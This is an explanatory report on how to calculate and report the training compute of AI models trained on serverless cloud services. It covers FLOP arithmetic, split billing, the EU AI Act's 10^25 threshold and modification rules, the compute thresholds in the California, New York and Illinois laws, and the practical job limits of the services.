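# Measuring and reporting AI training compute bought through serverless cloud services

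## Training compute and the ways cloud services charge for it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to identify models whose developers have extra duties, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. A developer (the party that trains a model or materially changes it) can calculate the number fairly directly when it owns its machines or rents them whole. The calculation is harder with serverless cloud services, where the customer submits work and pays for use while the operator chooses and runs the machines. The operator bills the customer in seconds, credits or units of text, and someone must convert that bill into a count of operations.

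### Operations and chips

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has covered. In this comparison, a chip's FLOP/s is its speed. A threshold in FLOP is a total amount of compute, like a distance, so a developer can reach it with many chips in a month or with few chips over several years.

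Large training runs use accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using Nvidia's A100 GPU, which has a rated peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at its peak rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP). At that rate, a thousand A100s would need 53 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

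No real job runs flat out. Chips wait for data, for memory and for each other, and the share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, a figure picked here only for illustration, the thousand A100s would need about two and a half years instead of one. The full sum is

training compute = number of accelerators × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

and it explains why an accelerator-hour (one accelerator allocated for one hour, busy or idle) is not a fixed quantity of training compute. There is also a route that avoids the hardware altogether. A developer that knows the size of its model and the amount of data it trained on can calculate the operations from those two.

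### The stages of training

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the computer runs data forward through the model, compares the output with the correct output, works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. Language models process text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and a large training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

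Pre-training does this on a large, varied dataset and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or a style of answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the update adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers also generate synthetic data by having a model write examples, then train another model or the same one on them.

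Generating rollouts and synthetic data often takes a lot of computation, but this computation is inference, which runs the model without updating its weights. Whether it counts toward the training total depends on the rule being applied.

The importance of the later stages has also changed. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent of the compute of pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew, excluding a small robotics model at about 200 per cent. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the rest was so small and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each new version would need a new measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have both become more important relative to pre-training. It gives no new percentage, so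 the 1 per cent should be read as a 2024 figure. This change especially matters for serverless services because several of them sell these later stages.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators who want to identify dangerous models before release need something they can measure by then, and capability is hard to measure early. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned model and data before training starts. Compute also correlates loosely with capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be better at real tasks. A rule based on compute can also leave out most universities and small firms, because large training runs are too expensive for them. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26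 about $70 million, assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic.

Training compute is a poor proxy for risk, as its defenders admit. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler note that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that the measure ignores how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which tabulates the existing threshold regimes, finds none that attaches a duty to inference. Still, the California report and Heim and Koessler support nearly the same use of training compute, as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

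The precision a count needs depends on how close it is to the threshold. If a developer's best estimate is a hundredth of the threshold, the true figure could be ten times higher and still fall below it. A developer whose estimate is 80 per cent of the threshold has to account for every sizeable job.

### Five ways to buy compute

A customer who reserves a cluster commits to a set of machines for a period and pays for them even when they are idle. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) describes contracts of one or three years at discounts of up to 72 per cent, and shorter blocks of AI machines that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, book some weeks ahead.

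An hourly virtual machine requires no advance commitment. The customer picks a machine type, starts it, and pays until it stops. Sochat and Milroy found on-demand prices from $55.04 to $92.46 an hour for one AWS machine type, compared with $31.46 an hour for the same type in a block booked in advance. The highest price is almost three times the lowest for the same computing capacity, so the number of operations can't be reliably inferred from spending alone.

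The other three ways are serverless. *Cloud Programming Simplified* (Jonas, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), a survey from Berkeley, counts a service as serverless only if it bills by use and scales automatically, without the customer having to request machines. The survey acknowledges that the term is arguably an oxymoron, since servers still do the computing.

A serverless accelerator job is the most like ordinary rental of the three. The customer submits training code and the operator provides the GPUs to run it. Databricks' *AI Runtime* offers two Nvidia chips, the A10 and the more powerful H100. Microsoft, which sells the Databricks service on its Azure cloud, has listed the H100 at $7.00 per GPU-hour in one US region.

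A short-lived function is a small piece of code that starts when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a file, and stops when it finishes. AWS Lambda, which made these functions popular, bills by the millisecond and has no GPUs, according to Sochat and Milroy, though Google's equivalent can use them.

The customer of a per-token training service chooses a model, sends text and pays by the token, without renting machines. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list for the company's training service Tinker, gives separate prices per million tokens for reading a prompt, generating output and training.

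### One training run, three bills

Jonas and colleagues also list as a characteristic of serverless computing that storage and computation scale separately and are priced separately. With this decoupled billing, one company can charge for both as separate items on an invoice, or different companies can charge for each.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Modal, a serverless platform. The training text is stored in Amazon's storage service, S3, and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights, often with whatever the job needs to resume) are stored in Cloudflare's equivalent, R2. Modal's *Cloud bucket mounts* explains how to attach both stores to a job with a few lines of code. Each month, Amazon charges for storing the text, Cloudflare charges for storing the checkpoints, and Modal charges for the accelerators. Only Modal's bill helps in estimating the number of operations, but the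 other two are worth keeping because the stores they cover hold other evidence. The dates and names of the checkpoint files may be the best sign that Monday's job continued Friday's and that both belong to one model.

A single company can split its charges in a similar way. According to Weights & Biases' price page for its reinforcement learning service, *W&B Training Pricing*, the company bills rollouts as inference, by the token, and charges monthly for checkpoint storage. The weight updates run on a separate GPU cluster and are free during the public preview. A customer who added up only what it had paid for would therefore leave out the weight updates, the one part of the process that everyone agrees is training.

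### Who knows what

Four parties each have some of the information needed to measure training compute. Two of them are the platform operator, which sells the serverless service, and the cloud provider, which runs the accelerators and rents them out.

| Party | What it knows | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the data, and which jobs went into which model | The machines behind a serverless job and how busy they were |
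| Platform operator | The jobs: whose account, when, how long or how many tokens | What became of the result, and any work done elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | The machines: which chips, for how many hours | Whose job ran on machines that a platform operator rents |
| Regulator | What the other three tell it | Any independent measurement |

How much of the hardware a customer can see varies with the service. Databricks customers can see a good deal, because they can monitor the GPUs while their code runs. Tinker customers see much less. When Thinking Machines launched Tinker, it said that it handled scheduling, resource allocation and failure recovery on its own internal clusters, and that several training runs shared one pool of compute. The runs can share compute because Tinker trains only a small add-on to each model and leaves the main weights unchanged. A customer's job may therefore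 not use a whole number of chips.

Sometimes two of the parties are one company, as with Tinker's clusters. In other cases the platform operator is an intermediary between the developer and the owner of the machines. Modal runs its customers' jobs across several clouds, as its *Region selection* explains, so the owner of the accelerators deals with Modal and may not know who the developer is. The arrangement can also vary within one product. With the older kind of Databricks service on Azure, the machines run in the customer's own Azure subscription; with the serverless kind, according to Microsoft's *Understand Azure Databricks architecture*, they run in the Databricks account. A developer that moves its code from the older kind to the serverless kind will therefore no longer see the machines in its own subscription, though its data may stay where it was, since serverless customers can still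 read from their own cloud storage.

The regulator is in the worst position to check how much compute a developer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every run. This is in tension with a common argument for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or the data. That seems right if the developer rents machines directly. If a platform operator rents them, the provider can confirm only the operator's total use, and only the operator's records could show how much of it was for a particular developer.

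Lawmakers set compute thresholds per model, but companies bill per account and per service, so the units do not match even when every record is available. For example, a query in Databricks' *Guides for AI Runtime* adds up a customer's serverless GPU usage into a single total that combines jobs for different models and includes failed jobs.

A developer might have two models, A and B. One team trained both on Databricks and was billed for 50,000 GPU-hours, which also covered abandoned experiments. Another team trained A with reinforcement learning on Tinker, under its own account, and was billed for three billion tokens. To calculate A's training compute, someone must first determine which of the GPU-hours were used for A, which neither bill shows. They must then convert the hours and tokens into the same unit, and finally check whether A started from a model that another company had already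 pre-trained.

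## Who must report, and which compute counts

Whether the other company's pre-training belongs in model A's total depends on which law applies. The European Commission would include it. California's legal definition can be read to include or exclude it. The developer of A therefore has legal questions to settle before calculating the total, starting with which rules, if any, cover the model.

### Which rules cover a model

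The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that supply a general-purpose AI model in the EU. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, chose training compute as a rough test of generality. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. However, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Companies responsible for general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

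The threshold that matters most for large models is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

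The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) show how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In May 2026, their download page still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. The Commission has promised to review that text as practice develops, so anyone counting compute should check for a newer version first.

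In the United States, state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

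The number is older than the state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in October 2023 to set which large training runs had to be reported to the federal government, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Federal bills could override the state rules or add to them, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

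### Who notifies the Commission, and when

The AI Act holds the provider responsible. A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Offering the model through an API, a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service for other people or affects their rights. A bank that trained a large general-purpose model on a serverless platform and used it only to decide on loans would probably be a provider, although the guidelines do not give that example.

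Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it, whichever is earlier. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold.

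That reasoning suits a reserved cluster much better than a serverless service, where the customer allocates nothing in advance and can keep submitting jobs. The guidelines contain no separate timing rule for serverless services. However, a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify if it can reasonably foresee that the total is likely to pass the threshold.

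Suppose a provider finishes pre-training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then approves six months of reinforcement learning on a serverless platform, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The total passes 10^25 FLOP in the fourth month, but we infer from the foreseeability test that the two-week reporting period starts on the day the provider approved the plan. If the jobs accumulated without a plan, the start date is much harder to determine.

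*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed that providers notify when they commit the resources for pre-training. It also asked for more clarity about how certain a provider must be that it will cross the threshold. The guidelines' phrase "reasonably likely" leaves much of this unclear.

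The notification must include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it and where it approximated. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. The provider may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Citing safeguards does not support the argument, because the Commission considers that the risks of a model with safeguards still need managing.

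### What goes into the EU total

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, including one tested against the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider must calculate a cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A job that generates private training data therefore counts toward the higher threshold but, on a plain reading, not toward the lower one.

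The annex to the guidelines gives these examples for the cumulative total.

| Work | Treatment | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Include | Covers every stage of training |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Include | Discarded samples count too |
| Training weights that the model inherits or merges | Include | Covers starting from an existing model and averaging several models |
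| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | May leave out | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | May leave out | Only if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | May leave out | Only if they helped solely through what people learned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | May leave out | In distillation, a model learns to imitate another, its parent |
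| Training reward models and value functions | May leave out | These helper models score or predict results during reinforcement learning |
| Recomputing activations | May leave out | Activations are intermediate results, which a computer may delete and recalculate to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it took 100 to find those 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the data, the developer may exclude that compute. To use this exclusion, the developer needs a record of what happened to each batch, because the two kinds of job could look identical on an invoice.

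Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in the list, because the annex does not mention rollouts. Rollouts, including those that score badly, probably belong in the cumulative total because they resemble private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities. Weights & Biases bills them as inference, but that does not affect their legal treatment. It is less clear whether they also count toward the narrower total, because generating a rollout is inference and the model is updated afterwards.

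For helper models, the exclusion covers the compute used to train a reward model. The annex doesn't address the compute used to run that model to score millions of rollouts, but the general rule seems to include it. In distillation, the compute used to train the parent model may be excluded, but if the parent generates private text to train the new model, the rule on synthetic data appears to count the compute used to generate it. Both readings are inferences from the wording.

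Under the rule on inherited weights, if model A began as another company's model, its cumulative total starts with that company's pre-training. Merging can raise the total more abruptly. If a developer averages the weights of two models, one trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 5 × 10^24, the merged model has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging itself takes almost no computation. Developers often merge two fine-tuned versions of one base model, and the annex does not specify whether to count the shared pre-training twice. Counting it once seems right because the base model was pre-trained only once.

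The annex's exclusion for public data sets no condition on who generated the data or when it became public. Read literally, it means a developer could spend a great deal of compute generating synthetic data, publish the dataset, train on it and leave the generation compute out of its count. The Commission may well reject such a count, given its general rule, but the text does not prevent it.

Crashed jobs are also missing from the list. When a job fails and resumes from its last checkpoint, the updates made after that checkpoint are lost. They contributed nothing to the finished model, so the general rule suggests that a developer may leave out the compute spent on them. Including it is the cautious choice if the developer can't tell from the records where the useful work ended.

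It is also unclear when a provider can stop counting compute. The Commission regards all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as work on the same model, even after release. But the recital that explains cumulative compute refers to activities that improve a model before deployment. The guidelines do not reconcile the two, but they require monitoring throughout the model's life, so a provider would be unwise to stop counting at release.

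### Modifying another company's model

Most customers of a fine-tuning service start from a model they did not make. The European Commission does not want every such customer to become a provider, so it has set an indicative limit of a third of the original model's training compute. A company whose modification used more than that becomes the provider of the modified model, but it must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

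The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers cross the one-third threshold only in exceptional circumstances. Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure for the largest ordinary case of fine-tuning is about 14 per cent, well below the threshold, which supports that description. But reinforcement learning has grown since then, and the Commission expects more modifiers to cross the threshold.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. This substitute can be much stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 2 × 10^24, sixty times the lower substitute. A modifier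 near the limit therefore has good reason to estimate the original's compute from its published size and training data.

The guidelines refer to "the modification" as if it were a single event, but people using serverless services seldom modify a model only once. A team might run forty fine-tuning jobs over a year, each building on the one before. The Commission's concern is how far the finished model differs from the original, which implies that the team should add up the compute from every job in the chain that led to it. Counting only the latest job would let any modifier stay below a third indefinitely by splitting the work into small jobs.

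The one-third limit also fits awkwardly with the rule on inherited weights. If an original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the modifier added only 22 per cent, so under the indicative limit it is not the provider of the new model, and the original provider did not make the modification. Nobody appears to owe a notification. If the modifier adds 4 × 10^24 instead, it becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.3 × 10^25, and presumably has to notify. The guidelines don't cover either example. The modifier in the first case could still count as the provider, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the actual test.

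### The three state laws

California's definition of a frontier model, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other work by which the developer materially changes an earlier foundation model. The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match it almost word for word.

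New York's law originally also required training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, brought the law into line with California's. The amendment also changed the test for who counts as a *large* frontier developer, and so has the heavier duties, from compute to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

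| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless public | No mention in the definition | No mention in the definition | No mention in the definition |
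| Revenue condition | None | Above $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates, for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Compute figure in required filings | Yes, in the notification | Not among the listed contents | Not among the listed contents, but the state may require more | Not in the transparency report; the state sets the contents of a separate disclosure statement |
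| Main dates | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The greatest practical difference is in the row on filings. The EU provider must send its compute figure to a regulator. In the three states, the figure determines whether a developer has duties, but those duties mostly concern things other than compute. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

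Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of risks from their internal use of frontier models. In New York and Illinois, they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of compliance with its transparency and risk-management rules. A developer that wrongly concludes it is below 10^26 operations does none of this, and there may be no filing that would let anyone spot the mistake.

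It is unclear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts under the three state definitions. They list what the total "shall include", so it could also include items not on the list. Rollouts are more likely to count, because the list includes reinforcement learning, which cannot take place without them. A separate job that writes training text before the run begins may or may not count. None of the definitions has a list of exclusions like the EU's, so developers have no explicit permission to leave out reward models or recomputed activations. These are all inferences from short definitions.

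Inherited compute is an even harder case. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model for which that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a customer adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that another company pre-trained with 9 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model, but the customer has used only a fifth of the threshold itself. The phrase "has used, or intends to use" suggests that the customer is not a frontier developer. However, the quantity measured against the threshold expressly includes the original run, and someone could argue that the customer takes on that quantity along with the weights.

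The Illinois law covers a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits the phrase about what that person has used or intends to use. This slightly strengthens the argument for including inherited compute there. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, though California's legislature passed one in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model under that bill.

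Splitting training between related companies would not reduce a model's total compute, since the threshold applies to the model, but it could obscure who the developer is. All three laws combine affiliates' revenue, but their definitions of a frontier developer do not explicitly combine affiliates' compute. In New York and Illinois, a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which would probably cover two subsidiaries training one model together. California's list of definitions does not include "person".

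These definitions may change soon. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review them by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. When making recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### When a platform operator runs the training

In the EU, a customer who chooses the base model, the data and the method will usually be the provider, even if a platform operator runs the job on machines that the customer never sees. In a close parallel, the European Commission says that a company is the provider if it has another company develop a model on its behalf and places that model on the market. Since the company that develops the model is not the provider in that case, we can infer that an operator that only carries out the customer's instructions is not the provider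 either.

In the state laws, which do not use the market as a test, the phrase "initiated the training of" describes a customer who submits a job quite well. But the word "trained" could also cover the operator, since its software literally carried out the training on machines it owns or rents, and nothing in the text limits a model to one frontier developer. The duties suggest a narrower reading. A frontier developer must publish the model's intended uses, and a large one must describe how it decides whether to release a model. An operator that only runs other people's jobs knows neither. The customer is the more natural developer, though none of the three statutes mentions platforms or settles the point.

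The answer changes as the operator makes more of the decisions. At one extreme, a customer uploads documents and describes the result it wants, and the operator selects the base model, sets up the training and keeps the weights. There is then a good case that the operator trained the model under the state laws, and the customer may have initiated the training, so both could be frontier developers. In the EU, the answer would still depend largely on whose name was on the product.

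Another difficulty with fine-tuning through an API is that the operator is sometimes also the company that made the original model. A footnote in the guidelines calls for case-by-case assessment of whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider keeps the weights and the customer can only send requests to the fine-tuned model, the provider may be the modifier. The compute would then presumably count toward the provider's running total for its model, and the customer would not need to do the one-third calculation. If the customer can download the weights and release them, the customer looks much more like the modifier.

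The state definitions seem to lead to the opposite result in this last case, because they count modifications that "the developer" applies. A modification that a customer designs and orders is arguably not the original developer's, even if it runs on the developer's own servers. The same fine-tuning job could therefore count toward the original developer's total in the EU but toward no one's total in California.

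A customer can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in the contract who chooses the training method, who controls the weights and who will supply the usage figures. The contract won't bind a regulator, but it would be useful evidence of who did what. Without it, a customer may have to report a compute total it has no right to obtain.

### Duties that do not depend on the count

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute total is low, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission judges this by criteria in an annex to the Act, and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

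Designation can also be used against a provider that passed 10^25 FLOP and failed to notify. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition for classification, and the provider may be fined. If an undercount were discovered two years later, the provider would have missed two years of obligations.

The Act classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, even if the model has not passed 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. The duty to notify is narrower. Unless the Commission adopts further criteria, it arises only from the 10^25 threshold or from a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Similarly, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if, exceptionally,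 it can perform a wide range of tasks.

The states have no comparable route. Under their definitions, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report serious incidents involving such models. The states' other triggers apply only once a model has passed the compute threshold. Developers with revenue above $500 million then have the heavier duties, and New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes ownership.

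## How much of a large training run serverless services can carry

No serverless service with a published job limit comes close to running all of a frontier model's pre-training in one job. Modal's largest cluster has 64 GPUs, while a run of 10^25 FLOP needs several thousand for three months. But a single serverless job can reach the EU's lower thresholds in weeks. Serverless services also suit much of the work around pre-training.

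### The thresholds in chip-hours

Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require about 3,250 chips. The 40 per cent is an assumption, but the total isn't very sensitive to it. At 30 per cent the run would take 9.4 million H100-hours, and at 50 per cent it would take 5.6 million.

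| Training compute | Why it matters | H100-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Time on 64 H100s | Cost at serverless list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 | EU limit for modifying a model without systemic risk, if the original's compute is unknown | 23,000 | 11 | 15 days | $92,000 to $164,000 |
| 10^23 | EU test for a general-purpose model | 70,000 | 33 | 46 days | $280,000 to $490,000 |
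| 3.3 × 10^24 | EU limit for modifying a model with systemic risk, if the original's compute is unknown | 2.3 million | 1,080 | 4 years | $9 million to $16 million |
| 10^25 | EU systemic-risk threshold | 7 million | 3,250 | 12.5 years | $28 million to $49 million |
| 10^26 | State thresholds | 70 million | 32,500 | 125 years | $280 million to $490 million |

The lower cost in each row uses Modal's listed H100 price of $0.001097 per second ($3.95 an hour), and the higher cost uses the Databricks price of $7.00 an hour. Both prices are far above the rental price behind Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Billing by the second is worth paying extra for when demand is intermittent, but a developer that runs 3,250 chips continuously for three months gets little benefit from it.

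A small company could afford the first two rows. For less than half a million dollars, and without renting a cluster, it could train a model large enough to meet the EU's compute test for a general-purpose model.

### What the services offer

Modal's *Multi-node clusters* describes a beta feature that allows clusters of up to 64 GPUs. Customers on Modal's cheapest plan can use only 10 GPUs at once. According to Databricks' *Workload YAML reference*, which states no maximum, customers can request H100s in multiples of eight, "such as 8, 16, or 64". On Azure, Databricks stops a job after seven days, so a longer training run has to save a checkpoint and restart from it. Sixty-four H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP in seven days, less than half of the lowest figure in the table.

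Other services allow much less. Databricks' *Distributed training in notebooks* describes a simpler way to start a job from an interactive notebook, but the job can use only one machine with eight GPUs and stops after three hours unless the customer changes the setting. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, allows four H100s per training job. Google's Cloud Run attaches one GPU to each running copy of a program. According to Google Cloud's *Configure GPUs for Cloud Run jobs*, a new project automatically receives a quota of three GPUs of a given type per region, subject to availability, and the customer must apply for more.

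These limits apply to customers who sign up without negotiating, and a large customer may be able to get more. Runpod, for example, offers clusters of up to 512 GPUs, but customers who want more than eight machines have to contact its sales team. That product is closer to a rented cluster than to a serverless function. Even at the maximum size, 512 H100s would take about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

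Some operators direct training customers away from their serverless products. fal's *Introduction to Compute*, for example, recommends the company's dedicated machines for training runs and long fine-tuning jobs.

### Why short-lived functions fit badly

Short-lived functions are the least suitable serverless service for training a large model. AWS limits a Lambda function to 10,240 MB of memory and, ordinarily, 15 minutes of running time. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, so holding them would require about 20 functions. Training needs roughly eight times as much memory, because it must also store gradients (the calculated direction of each adjustment) and other working values.

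Slow data exchange makes it less practical to split the model among functions. Functions generally can't connect to one another, and they lose whatever is in their memory when they stop, so anything one function has to pass to another, or to its own replacement, must go through external storage.

Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Serverless Machine Learning Training*, built a system called LambdaML to test how well training could work under these conditions. At the time, Lambda functions had at most 3 GB of memory. Each function loaded its share of the training data from Amazon's S3 storage, kept its own copy of the model, calculated an update and wrote it to storage as a file. In the simplest version, one function then read all the files, merged them and wrote back the result for the others to read. As the 15-minute limit approached, a function saved a checkpoint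 and started a replacement to continue from it.

Jiang and colleagues also derived a formula for the time this takes. In slightly simplified form, one round of computing and exchanging updates takes

time per round = (3w − 2) × (m / (w × B) + L) + C / w

where w is the number of functions, m the size of the model, B the speed of the storage, L the delay for each transfer, and C the time one function would need to do all the computing alone. Adding functions reduces the computing time, C / w. It does not reduce the time spent moving data, which never falls much below 3m / B and eventually rises because of the delays. Rented machines can exchange updates directly, so the factor for them is 2w − 2, and their connections are usually faster.

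At the measured S3 speed of 65 MB per second, the formula predicts 2.8 seconds of communication per round for a 12 MB model on ten functions. The measured time was 3.1 seconds. For a 200 GB model, the formula predicts more than two and a half hours per round. This extrapolates far beyond anything tested, and storage may be faster now. But even with storage ten times as fast, communication in each round would take about 15 minutes, which is the longest a function can run.

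### Two comparisons on very small models

The main advantage of functions in the LambdaML tests was their fast startup. Ten functions started in 1.3 seconds, while a cluster of ten rented machines took more than two minutes. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model, preparing the data and testing several training settings took 96 seconds and cost $0.47 on functions, compared with 233 seconds and $0.31 on rented machines without GPUs.

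The advantage disappeared with MobileNet, a small 12 MB neural network for recognising images. The same procedure took 1,712 seconds and cost $8.37 on functions, compared with 1,350 seconds and $1.74 on rented machines. A machine with an Nvidia T4 GPU trained MobileNet eight times faster than the best arrangement of functions, at less than a ninth of the cost. With ResNet50, an 89 MB network, the functions ran out of memory when the researchers doubled the batch size from 32 to 64 images.

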